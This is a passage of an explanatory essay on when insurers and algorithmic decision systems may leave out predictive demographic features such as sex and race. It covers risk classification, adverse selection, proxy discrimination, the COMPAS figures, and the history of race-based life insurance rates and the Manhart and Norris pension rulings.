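# When AI decision systems should refuse predictive demographic features: lessons from insurance

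## How group membership enters insurance prices and AI decisions

Insurers cannot know in advance who will make a claim, so they sort customers into classes and charge each class roughly what its members cost on average. Actuaries call this risk classification. Insurers have long used age and sex to classify customers, and they once used race. Courts and legislatures have since forbidden the use of some of these features, sometimes without disputing the statistics behind them. Lenders, employers and hospitals now sort people with statistical models that work on the same principle, so they face the question insurers have long faced of when to leave out a feature that would improve predictions.

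Car insurance for young drivers is the simplest case. According to *Young Drivers* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency NHTSA, male drivers aged 15 to 20 were in fatal crashes in 2024 at a rate of 56.72 per 100,000 licence holders, compared with 20.27 for female drivers of the same age. Part of the gap exists because young men drive more, and the gap is smaller per mile driven. *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, reports 9.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles for males aged 16 to 19 in 2022 and 5.2 for females. Driving behaviour probably explains some of the rest. NHTSA found that 39% of the young men and 20% of the young women driving in fatal crashes in 2024 were speeding.

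If an insurer uses such figures to charge young men more, its prices follow the two groups' costs more closely. But it also charges a careful 19-year-old for crashes that other men cause, because of a feature he cannot change. Even at the male rate, fewer than one licensed young man in 1,700 is a driver in a fatal crash in a given year. Deciding whether an insurer may price this way is no easier when a model sets the price.

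### From expected claims to a premium

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a professional standard for American actuaries, describes risk classification as placing people in groups that reflect the relative likelihood of expected outcomes. *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains in detail how British insurers do this. The Association of British Insurers paid for the study while European institutions were debating a ban on pricing by sex, so its forecasts of harm call for some caution, but its description of the mechanics is standard.

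An insurer first estimates how often a customer will claim and how much a claim will cost. A driver with a 10% chance of a claim that costs 4,000 on average has expected claims of 400. Insurers make these estimates by fitting a generalised linear model, a form of regression, to the records of past policies. The model usually multiplies a base figure by a number for each feature, so a base of 400 and a multiplier of 1.5 give 600. Any feature that an insurer uses to set a premium is a rating factor. For cars, Oxera lists age, sex, marital status, occupation, years with a licence, past accidents, convictions, the type of vehicle and the postcode, among others. Factors can also interact. An 18-year-old man with a high-performance car may pay more than the separate effects of his age, sex and car would suggest. The insurer then adds overheads and the cost of capital, and may raise or lower the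 final price for commercial reasons.

According to Oxera, a rating factor need only correlate reliably with claims and stay reasonably stable over time; it need not cause them. Sex works well as a rating factor because it is easy to record and verify, and it is informative about things the insurer cannot see, such as a taste for risk. How informative it is depends on age. In British quotes from 2010 for the same car, young women were charged much less than young men, but the gap had narrowed by age 25 and disappeared by 35. American fatal-crash rates per licence holder, by contrast, stay far apart into old age (23.48 for men and 8.44 for women at 65 and over). The two sets of figures come from different countries and years. Fatal crashes are also only a small part of what insurers pay for, so a large gap in fatal-crash rates does not establish a large gap in claims.

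Actuaries call a premium actuarially fair when it equals the expected cost of claims given the available information. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, write this premium as μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], where Y is the cost of claims and x represents the customer's features. Because the fair premium depends on the available information, two insurers with different data can quote the same driver different prices that are both actuarially fair. Adding sex to the data changes the actuarially fair price for nearly everyone, even if they all drive the same way as before.

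### Two groups and one price

An invented example shows what happens when an insurer may not tell two groups apart. Each group has 100 members. In the first, each member has a 10% chance of a claim that costs 4,000 on average; in the second the chance is 15%. Expected claims are therefore 400 a head in the first group and 600 in the second. Leaving overheads and profit aside, an insurer that separates the groups charges 400 and 600. If everyone must pay the same, the price that covers the insurer's costs is

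(100 × 400 + 100 × 600) / 200 = 500.

The insurer collects 100,000 in both cases. Under the single price, however, every member of the lower-cost group pays 100 more than their expected claims and every member of the higher-cost group pays 100 less, so 10,000 passes from the first group to the second. This is called a cross-subsidy. The purpose of insurance is to move money from people who have no accident to people who have one, but a cross-subsidy is predictable before anyone has had an accident. Oxera leaves open whether such a transfer is desirable, on the ground that economic analysis cannot decide how to weigh a pound saved by one group against a pound lost by another.

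A price of 500 breaks even only if everybody stays. Suppose that 25 members of the cheaper group find 500 too much and cancel. The remaining 175 people have expected claims of 75 × 400 + 100 × 600 = 90,000, but at 500 each they pay only 87,500. To break even, the insurer must raise the price to about 514. The 75 cheaper members who stayed now overpay by 114, so some of them may leave too, and if they all left, the price would reach 600. Economists call this adverse selection. When high and low risks pay one price, people who know they are high risks tend to buy more cover and low risks tend to buy less. The figure of 25 is an assumption, and the size of the effect depends on how many people leave at each price. Where the law requires drivers to have insurance, even Oxera, whose study emphasises the costs of a ban, thought a large effect across the market unlikely.

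### The same prediction in other hands

Machine-learning models do the same job as the regression with less guidance from the analyst, and often use many more features. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that insurers are increasingly adopting them, most commonly neural networks and gradient boosting. A gradient-boosting model builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. It finds combinations of features in the data that an actuary would usually have to specify in a regression. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) compared the two kinds of model on the same pricing task. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, predicted claims more accurately than the regression but also produced larger disparities on their measures of fairness.

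Most of this also applies outside insurance. A lender estimates the probability of default from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, then sets an interest rate or declines the loan. An employer's screening model predicts how well applicants would do the job. A diagnostic model estimates the probability of a disease from symptoms, test results and, often, age and sex. Each system learns an average outcome for people with certain features and applies it to someone new who has them.

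The harm a mistake does, and who bears it, varies with the type of decision. If a lender leaves sex out of its model, some borrowers pay more and others pay less. If a doctor leaves it out of a diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment, and no other patient benefits.

### Accurate averages, prejudice and false beliefs

A protected feature is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that is legally or ethically suspect as a ground for treating people differently. Philosophers disagree about what gives a feature this status, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* reviews several proposals. One is that people cannot choose the feature, which fits race and age but fits religion and marital status badly. Another is that the feature shapes how people deal with one another across many areas of life, as sex does but eye colour does not. A third limits discrimination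 to features that mark out disadvantaged groups. On that view, a surcharge for young men may not count as discrimination, while a lower pension for women might.

In 2010 a 65-year-old British man could exchange £100,000 for a pension of £6,510 a year for life, according to Oxera. A woman of the same age got £6,111 a year because she could expect to live almost three years longer. Pricing by sex therefore favoured men in the pension market, although it favoured women in another.

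*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three sources of unequal treatment. In the first, taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group and will turn down good workers to avoid it. The economist Gary Becker gave this its standard model in 1957. In the second, statistical discrimination, an employer without any such dislike treats people differently because of an accurate average about their group. In the third, the employer acts on an average that is wrong.

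Statistical discrimination arises because information about individuals is imperfect. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) sets out, an employer sees a noisy signal of each applicant's productivity and also knows the applicant's group. Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test, their groups average 60 and 50, and a good estimate gives equal weight to the score and the group average. The employer's best guesses are then 65 and 60, so the applicants are valued differently despite having the same score, even though no one is hostile or mistaken. If a better test deserved nine-tenths of the weight, the guesses would be 69 and 68. The group average matters less when the employer has more information about the person, a point that *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) also makes. In car insurance, a device that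 records speed and braking could provide that information, though it would reduce drivers' privacy.

False averages are easy to mistake for the other two kinds. Bohren and her co-authors ran a hiring experiment in which some participants acted as workers and answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers, looked at 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay for each. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians had done equally well. Women had done worse than men, and the gap was larger than the employers believed. An observer who compared only wages and scores would have attributed the lower offers to Americans to dislike, but most of the difference came from a wrong belief. When the employers learned the true averages, they moved their offers towards them. Of 105 economics papers on discrimination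 that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, only 6.7% examined whether the beliefs in question were accurate.

The same caution applies to models. A model trained on repayments learns how often people defaulted, but one trained on loan officers' past decisions also learns the officers' errors, and its output looks just as statistical. Dropping a false average improves prediction, so there is little to argue about. It is harder to decide when to refuse a protected feature, which means not letting it affect outcomes even though using it would improve prediction.

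### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

The law mainly distinguishes cases by how the protected feature enters the decision. In direct discrimination, the feature itself is a ground for worse treatment, with or without ill will. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer who wants a full staff fires a woman because women of her age are likely to take leave after a pregnancy. He discriminates by sex even though his reasoning is statistical. Charging young men a higher premium has the same form. In the European Union, the Test-Achats ruling of 2011 ended insurers' exemption from equal treatment of the sexes. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) explains that a man and a woman with the same risk profile must therefore pay the same premium.

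Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The US legal term is disparate impact. If an employer dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, most of the people dismissed will be women, even though the rule isn't based on sex. A fire service might defend such a rule if the work really required that height, and much of the argument in actual cases is about whether such a defence succeeds.

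Height in this example is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. Insurance data contain many proxies, such as occupation and engine size. Both help to predict claims, and Oxera expected insurers to rely on such factors more heavily if they could no longer use sex. A powerful car may cause more damage whoever drives it, and charging for that is ordinary risk classification. But if more men than women drive powerful cars, the model may also use engine size as evidence of the driver's sex and set the price partly on that basis. This second effect is proxy discrimination, the part of a permitted feature's effect that arises only because the feature reveals the protected one. Deleting the protected feature does not remove this discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues show that a price calculated without sex is still an average of the male and female prices,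 weighted by how likely the customer is to be a man or a woman given the other features.

Actuaries disagree about how much of this is illegal under European law. Lindholm and his co-authors read the ban on indirect discrimination as requiring an adjustment for proxies, while *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration* treats proxies for sex as largely permitted. New York's financial regulator asks insurers to show that their data do not serve as proxies for protected classes in ways that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) tries to turn this into a statistical test.

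There are five positions on how to treat a protected feature that is predictive. The first is to use any predictive feature. The second is to refuse certain features on principle, and the third is to remove the influence of their proxies as well. The fourth is to judge a system by its average results across groups rather than by its inputs, and the fifth is to decide case by case, depending on the decision and the feature. The disagreement is partly moral and partly about three factual questions: how bans affected prices and demand, whether a modern model can avoid using group membership that it can infer, and whether anyone can enforce a refusal to use a feature.

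## The case for using every feature that predicts

Actuaries who defend pricing by sex or age usually start from fairness. They argue that people who pose the same risk should pay the same premium, and people who pose different risks should pay different ones. On this view, an insurer that distinguishes men from women is only doing its job. At a Society of Actuaries session in 1988, when insurers faced complaints about testing applicants for HIV antibodies, a speaker blamed part of the dispute on confused terminology and defended "discrimination" as a perfectly good word. The American law professors Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014) write that the law lets insurers discriminate so that premiums can match risks and customers have a reason to reduce their risks. Economists add that insurance markets work badly when insurers cannot tell risks apart. More recently, machine learning researchers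 have argued that omitting a protected feature from a model can hurt the group the omission was meant to help.

### Equal risks and equal prices

Under a single price, low-risk policyholders subsidize high-risk ones. Anyone who calls this unfair has to explain why low-risk policyholders are entitled to the whole benefit of their low risk. The legal scholar Spencer Kimball thought an insurer should measure the burden each policyholder places on the common fund and "charge exactly for it, no more and no less". Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, considers this conclusion hasty. Many businesses charge a flat rate to customers who cost them different amounts, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the customers who cost less.

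Pantin also defends risk-based prices by comparing what each customer gains from being insured. In his example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical bills of $5,000 a year, while the healthier David expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected bills to avoid the uncertainty, which comes to $6,250 for Charles and $4,375 for David. At a single price of $4,250, Charles gains $2,000 from the policy and David gains $125. If each pays his own expected cost, the gains are $1,250 and $875. The total is $2,125 either way, but risk-based prices divide it more equally. The argument assumes that people with higher expected losses are willing to pay more for cover, and that a dollar is worth as much to one customer as to another.

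It also counts only the gain from the insurance contract. Someone who cares how the two men's lives go overall will find little reassurance in an even split of $2,125, because Charles is ill and pays $1,500 more than David. Pantin agrees that society may owe Charles compensation but thinks the government should pay it. Even his recent defence of actuarial fairness stops short of using every predictive feature, since he allows exceptions for insurance that meets a basic need and for classifications that demean people, such as race.

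Actuarial fairness also does not settle which classes an insurer should use, and these must be chosen before the insurer can charge people what they are expected to cost. A 19-year-old man may also be a nurse, a rural driver and the owner of a small car, and each of these classes has its own average cost. Abraham (1985), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, observed that different classification methods spread risk differently and create different incentives for safety.

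Actuaries can argue that insurers should use the finest classes their data support, and that competition pushes them to do so, because an insurer that spots a cheaper subgroup can win those customers with a lower price. *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling* (Green, 2026) reports that American property insurers are closer than ever to pricing each customer individually. But the economist Judson Boomhower told Green that insurers still differ widely in how finely they price wildfire risk, partly because detailed pricing is expensive to build and to get past regulators. Insurers stop refining their classes when more detail is no longer profitable, and that stopping point has little to do with fairness. If an insurer could predict every loss perfectly, each premium would equal the customer's own loss, leaving no risk to insure.

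### Insurers who cannot tell risks apart

The best-known economic argument concerns markets in which customers know more than insurers. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled two kinds of customer who differ only in their probability of an accident, which they know but insurers do not. Customers dislike risk and can buy only one policy. Any insurer may enter the market with any combination of premium and cover, and each takes its rivals' offers as given.

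The two groups from the earlier example, with a 10% and a 15% chance of losing 4,000, illustrate the argument. Suppose every customer starts with 10,000 and has logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which losing a given sum hurts more when a person has less.

If all insurers sell full cover at 500, a rival can offer to pay 3,000 of the 4,000 loss for a premium of 350. Low-risk customers prefer this policy, because they save 150 for certain and probably won't have an accident. High-risk customers keep full cover. The rival pays out 300 per customer on average and makes 50, while the original insurers are left with customers who pay 500 but cost 600 on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that a rival can draw low-risk customers away from any policy that both kinds of customer buy.

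Competition leads to two policies instead. High risks buy full cover at 600. Low risks want full cover at 400, but high risks would buy that policy too, and it would lose money. Insurers therefore reduce the cover on the cheaper policy until high risks no longer want it. With these figures, the policy covers only about 1,200 of the 4,000 loss and costs about 120. Low risks pay a fair rate but are left mostly uninsured, and high risks gain nothing from this. If insurers could tell the two groups apart, low risks would get full cover at 400, and high risks would be no worse off because they would still pay 600.

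The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. When few customers are high-risk, a shared policy costs low-risk customers so little extra that they prefer it to limited cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that no set of policies is stable in that case. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let insurers and customers choose what information to disclose. In their model a stable outcome always exists, in which both groups buy the same policy and high-risk customers buy extra cover on top. High-risk customers then do benefit from the presence of low-risk ones.

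In *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, a survey of this literature, Dionne and Rothschild (2014) show that the effects of a ban also depend heavily on the surrounding law. If everyone must buy the same full cover, low-risk people cannot switch to a policy that covers less, so a ban on classification only moves money between groups. If people may go without insurance, adverse selection can in the worst case destroy the market. Compulsory car insurance is closer to the first situation and life insurance to the second.

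Pantin notes that economists have had surprising difficulty finding real markets that collapsed because buyers left in this way. He also points out that people who dislike risk will accept some overcharging. David, for example, would pay up to $4,375, so he stays when the price is $4,250. A few rough risk classes may be enough to keep such customers, and if so, adverse selection is not a reason to add another predictive feature.

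### When a ban wastes resources

A rating factor such as sex reveals only a little about an individual's risk. In 1986 the economists Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow asked whether banning such a factor is still wasteful. They assumed that customers know their own risk and that insurers can observe the factor at no cost.

Dionne and Rothschild explain the result with a model in which an insurer may use profits on one policy to cover losses on another. Low risks can gain from subsidising high risks, because the subsidy makes full cover cheaper for high risks. High risks are then less tempted by the policy meant for low risks, so the insurer can put more cover into that policy. Low risks gain overall only when high risks are a small enough share of customers, below about 35% with the figures used above.

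The effect of a ban on pricing by sex then depends on where each group lies relative to the cutoff. The table assumes equal numbers of women and men.

| High risks among women | High risks among men | High risks overall | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | None: no subsidy arises with or without it |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | Women lose and men gain nothing |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | Men gain at women's expense |

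In the second row, high risks are rare enough among women to support the subsidy, but not in the market as a whole. The ban takes the subsidy away from women without giving men anything. In the third row, the ban helps men, but Crocker and Snow still count it as inefficient because the government could lift it, tax one sex's policies and subsidise the other's, and make some people better off than under the ban and nobody worse off.

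Casey Rothschild (2011), in *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets*, extended the result to factors that are costly to observe. He also proposed a simpler form of compensation, described in his survey with Dionne. Under this scheme, everyone buys basic public cover at one price, which preserves the transfer to high-risk people, and private insurers classify freely when they sell additional cover. Geruso (2016), in *Demand Heterogeneity in Insurance Markets*, gives a different reason to think such bans are inefficient. People with the same expected costs may value insurance differently, and if these differences are related to age or sex, a single price leads some of them to choose the wrong amount of cover.

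Crocker and Snow's theorem compares a ban with the best available alternative, so it does not show that lifting a ban is an improvement on its own. In the third row, men would lose unless the tax or the public cover took effect when the ban was lifted. Dionne and Rothschild warn that a government may not know how much compensation to provide, especially where technology changes quickly, as in genetic testing. They advise "extreme caution" in using the argument.

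They also show that the answer can depend on when one judges the ban. People who do not yet know whether they are high or low risks may face a high premium, and being risk-averse, they would like protection against it. If everyone must buy full cover, a single price gives them that protection, though it looks like a transfer once people know their risks.

### Rewards for caution

Accurate prices can also change behaviour. Homeowners have a reason to replace a roof if doing so lowers their premium. Dionne and Rothschild describe a 1991 model by Eric Bond and Keith Crocker in which people differ only in their taste for a risky activity, such as smoking. If insurers can observe the activity and charge for it, each person takes its full cost into account and the market reaches an efficient outcome.

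Sex and race do not fit this model, because nobody can change them in response to a price. Defenders of a surcharge for young men can argue that it still discourages them from driving as much or from buying powerful cars, but this is a weak basis for the surcharge. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) raised the concern that cheaper cover would give young men worse incentives. It called the effect "likely to be very limited", even though it was based on a study for the German insurers' association, which opposed the ban.

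A better reply from actuaries is that sex stands in for habits insurers cannot see, so banning its use makes prices less accurate even if it changes nobody's driving. This argument is weaker where insurers can record speed and braking, because premiums based on those records are also lower for careful young men. But the line between conduct and circumstance is not always clear. Smoking looks like a choice, yet many smokers began young and became addicted. Pantin observes that the disputed rating factors tend to be those where people disagree about how much control anyone has over them.

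### Models that ignore race or sex

The machine-learning version of the argument separates a prediction from the decision based on it. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that concern for fairness should change how an institution uses a prediction, for example by setting different admission thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. In an empirical example on college admissions, they found that including race as a predictor could improve both equity and efficiency.

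Suppose that advanced courses predict graduation well for white applicants, whose schools offer many, but poorly for Black applicants, whose schools offer few. A model without race learns mainly from the larger white group. It may rank a Black applicant with middling grades and two advanced courses above another with excellent grades and none, even though the second is more likely to graduate. A college that uses this ranking to admit more Black students will then admit some who are less likely to graduate than others it rejects. A model that includes race can learn that advanced courses are less predictive for Black applicants, and the college can set its admission threshold afterwards.

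In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) proved that a decision-maker who wants fair outcomes should train the model on every predictive feature, including group membership, even when the data are biased. For instance, performance reviews may undervalue workers from a disadvantaged group but still contain some information about who works well. An employer who believes the reviews are biased can use them to rank applicants and set a lower threshold for that group. However, the employer needs a sound belief about the size of the bias, which the reviews cannot provide.

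The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker shares society's goals. A prejudiced firm could use extra features to screen out people it dislikes, so Rambachan and colleagues analysed private firms separately, assuming that groups with the same observed characteristics are equally productive on average. They found that a regulator should allow every predictive feature only if firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. Without that disclosure, the best rules resemble existing discrimination law. American colleges can no longer set the separate admissions thresholds that the remedy requires, because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions in 2023.

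*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool used in criminal courts that scored defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten without using their sex. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. These figures describe one county and a tool of the 2010s, but wherever women reoffend less often than men with similar records, a score that leaves out sex averages over the two groups and overstates the women's risk.

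Whether this matters for a decision depends on the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that a judge should detain a defendant when

r(x) ≥ c / b,

where r(x) is the defendant's probability of committing a crime if released, c is the cost of detention and b is the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. Applied to the Broward figures, a rule of detaining everyone who scores seven would hold men who exceed the threshold and women who do not. A judge who took sex into account could detain fewer people, mostly women, without any loss of public safety.

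Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to make predictions more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that the use of sex denied him due process. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument, reasoning that accuracy also benefits defendants, but it did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection.

Leaving out information can even be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Its estimates may be right on average for each neighbourhood, yet it will turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. In the paper's journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) found that formal fairness rules, including those that limit the influence of protected features, typically lead to policies that are worse on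 every goal than some available alternative.

Using a protected feature does not always help the disadvantaged group. A score that takes sex into account lowers the estimates for women and raises them for men. If a model found higher risk among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same records, adding race would raise the Black defendants' scores.

### Accurate predictions of unjust outcomes

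Such a finding might reflect how the police behave. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same minor offence, such as drug use, are often arrested at different rates. A model that predicts arrests can then overstate how often Black defendants will offend. Including race may make it better at predicting arrests without making it better at predicting crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, but they suggest predicting outcomes that the records measure more reliably, such as arrests for violent offences.

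Similarly, in education, *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara et al., 2024) found that models of college success were less accurate for racially minoritised students and that common corrections for bias generally failed to remove the disparities. The American Educational Research Association's summary, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, reports the researchers' warning that colleges using such models for admissions might reject applicants because earlier students of the same race had done less well. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) points out that deleting race from the records makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse. That is a good reason to collect race for testing, but an institution can do so without letting it affect anyone's outcome.

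Sometimes the records are accurate but the circumstances they describe are unjust. A poor family may live beside fire-prone land because it could not afford anywhere else, so its expected losses really are higher. Pantin replies that a ban on pricing by unchosen circumstances would have unpredictable effects. It would stop insurers from charging the family more for the fire risk, but also from charging it less for having a cheap house. Like many economists, he would rather keep prices accurate and help the family through taxes and public spending.

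A narrower ban could cover fire risk but not house values. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham argue that rules on insurance prices can sometimes redistribute more efficiently than taxes. If insurers must ignore a serious genetic condition, for example, the transfer to people who have it automatically reflects the extra cost of insuring them, and no official has to work out what each person is owed. Pantin accepts that this can justify bans in particular cases. He also concedes that legislatures may never pass the taxes his solution relies on, in which case the family would pay the higher premium without compensation.

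## How courts and legislatures came to refuse race and sex

American states began banning race as a rating factor in the 1880s. In 1978 and 1983 the US Supreme Court stopped employers from using sex to set pension contributions and benefits, and in 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled against pricing by sex in private insurance. Opponents of these practices mostly accepted that the groups' averages differed, so they objected on several other grounds. The scope of each ban depends on which objection its makers relied on.

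### Race in American life insurance

In the 1870s Prudential and Metropolitan Life began selling small policies to low-paid workers. Agents collected a few cents a week at the door, and the policy paid for a last illness and a burial. At first Black and white customers got the same terms. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen 2009) reports that in March 1881 Prudential told its agents that Black adults would get a third less cover for the same weekly premium, so they paid 50% more per dollar of cover. It also raised the weekly premium for Black children to five cents. Prudential's stated reason was "excessive mortality". Metropolitan had stopped insuring Black people, but it resumed later that year at two-thirds of the benefits it gave white customers.

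Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance rates in 1884, and several other northern states followed by the end of the century. Insurers protested without success. Prudential pulled out of the states that had passed the bans and later stopped soliciting Black customers anywhere. Metropolitan also withdrew, then returned with less visible ways of treating Black customers differently. The bans regulated prices but did not require companies to seek customers they expected to lose money on. Black-owned insurers, many with roots in older mutual aid societies, served much of the market that the white companies had abandoned.

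In 1896, 15 years after Prudential introduced the lower benefits, its statistician Frederick Hoffman published the best-known statistical defence of them, *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. According to the law-journal article *Life's Not Fair. Is Life Insurance?*, insurers and regulators widely accepted his analysis as a justification for charging by race, despite its many faults. In a later paper, Hoffman argued that races differ fundamentally in how long they live and called equal rates "the height of folly".

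*Race and Mortality* (1902), an article in a medical journal, used Hoffman's own tables to argue against him. Among adults in their late thirties and early forties, Irish Americans died at twice the rate of native-born white Americans, and Black Americans at nearly three times that rate. Hoffman had attributed the high death rate of white immigrants to dangerous jobs and poor living conditions. The article argued that the same explanation should apply to Black Americans, who lived and worked in even worse conditions. The article was prejudiced too, since it supposed that some races were content to live in squalor.

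This reply undermines Hoffman's biological explanation but not Prudential's prices, because a death from tuberculosis costs an insurer the same whether poverty or heredity caused it. Anyone who thought the prices were wrong needed an objection that would hold even if the mortality tables were accurate.

American insurers gave up race-based prices while the gap in mortality between Black and white Americans was still large. Metropolitan equalised rates on some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had adopted mortality tables that combined Black and white lives. Heen attributes the change to pressure from civil rights groups and to the discrediting of biological theories of race after the Second World War. Once insurers accepted that racism had helped cause Black Americans to die younger, they found it harder to present the difference as a neutral fact about risk. The change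 also cost them little, because people of both races were living longer and companies could equalise rates as part of a general price cut.

Insurers did not always correct the policies they had already sold. In a 1988 survey by state insurance regulators, 22 companies reported that they were still collecting race-based premiums on old policies. Policyholders sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which prohibits racial discrimination in contracts. In 2000 American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five southern states and their heirs. Some of these policyholders had been paying up to a third more than white customers until earlier that year. MetLife set aside $250 million to cover a dispute over its practices between 1901 and 1972, and settled in 2002. John Hancock agreed to pay $24.4 million in 2009.

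### The higher price of a woman's pension

The main American rulings on sex came from employment law. In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees and ran its own pension fund. Men and women with the same age, service and salary received the same monthly pension. But the department calculated that its female employees would live a few years longer on average, so it took 14.84% more from their pay than from that of comparable men.

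Women at the department sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the main point in their favour in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Both sides agreed that women live longer on average, but Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed out that many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and never collected the extra years of pension meant to make up for it. Because Title VII protects individuals, Stevens wrote, "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify treating her this way.

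The department replied that men would subsidise women if both paid the same. Stevens answered that better risks always subsidise worse ones in group insurance, and that only habit makes one such subsidy look less fair than another. In 1949 to 1951, a married 20-year-old man could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced one to 60.6. That gap was wider than the one between the department's male and female employees, yet the department did not charge married men more. It also did not apply its principle to death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer. Men and women contributed equally to these benefits, so by the department's own reasoning it was overcharging women.

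The department also claimed that it was charging for longevity and using sex only to estimate it. The Court rejected this because sex was the only predictor of longevity the department had used. As a result, the contribution rates matched employees' sex perfectly but their longevity poorly.

Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He argued that an employer can test whether a woman is strong enough for a job, but nobody can find out in advance when she will die. In his view, applying a reliable average to her was therefore as close to individual treatment as anyone could get. He thought sex stood in for all the causes of long life, including those that nobody had identified. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed only with the outcome, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual treatment from a pension fund.

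This objection is serious because Stevens had compared the surcharge to rejecting a tall woman for a job on the ground that women on average are too short, but an employer can measure a woman's height and can't measure how long she will live. The majority also can't have objected to averages as such, since every pension fund depends on them. Stevens left the question of fairness between groups to Congress, which had already ruled out classification by sex and race. He noted that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, and that nobody could reasonably read Title VII as allowing different take-home pay on that basis.

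### Equal contributions and smaller payments

Arizona's pension plan for state employees took equal contributions from men and women but paid women less each month after they retired. The state selected several insurance companies to run the plan, and all used sex-based mortality tables. One treated a woman as if she were a man six years younger. The tables did not account for smoking, drinking, weight or medical history. Nathalie Norris, who contributed $199.50 a month, sued on behalf of the state's female employees. Education Week (1983) reported that her lawyer put the difference at $34 a month.

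In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that men and women received annuities of equal value, because a woman's monthly payments were smaller but she could expect to receive more of them. Justice Thurgood Marshall found this circular, because the annuities have equal value only if someone has already used sex to predict how long each person will live, and the case was about whether an employer may do that. The Court ruled against Arizona by five votes to four. It also held the state responsible for the insurers' sex-based mortality tables, because the state had chosen the insurers.

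Marshall also answered the objection that nobody can test for longevity. He wrote that employers cannot test applicants for every relevant skill either, yet Title VII would not let them use race or sex to predict those skills, however strong the correlation. On this view, an employer may not use a protected feature even when it has no evidence about the individual, which is when a group average helps prediction most.

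Justice Lewis Powell had joined the majority in *Manhart* but dissented this time. He argued that insurance exists because nobody can predict how long a particular person will live, so a statute that requires attention to individuals has little relevance to it. He also warned that employees would suffer, because Arizona had stopped offering lifetime annuities after losing in the lower courts. An employee who wanted one now had to withdraw the savings, pay tax on them and buy it on the open market, where the price would probably depend on sex anyway.

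The cost of compliance depended on how employers equalised the payments. Powell cited a Labor Department study that estimated the cost at $85 million to $93 million a year nationwide if insurers moved men and women to a common rate. Raising women's benefits to the men's level would cost between $428 million and $676 million. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote gave Marshall his majority, thought a common table based on the whole workforce would satisfy the law. She also joined the dissenters in limiting the ruling to benefits from future contributions, because pension funds had not collected enough money to pay higher benefits from past contributions.

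### American insurance outside the workplace

These rulings bound employers but not insurers that sold directly to the public. In *Manhart* the U.S. Supreme Court said that an employer could set aside equal sums for each employee and let retirees buy their own annuities, and insurers were free to offer women lower monthly payments for the same money. This follows from a statute that covers only employment, though Burger thought it contradicted the rest of the decision.

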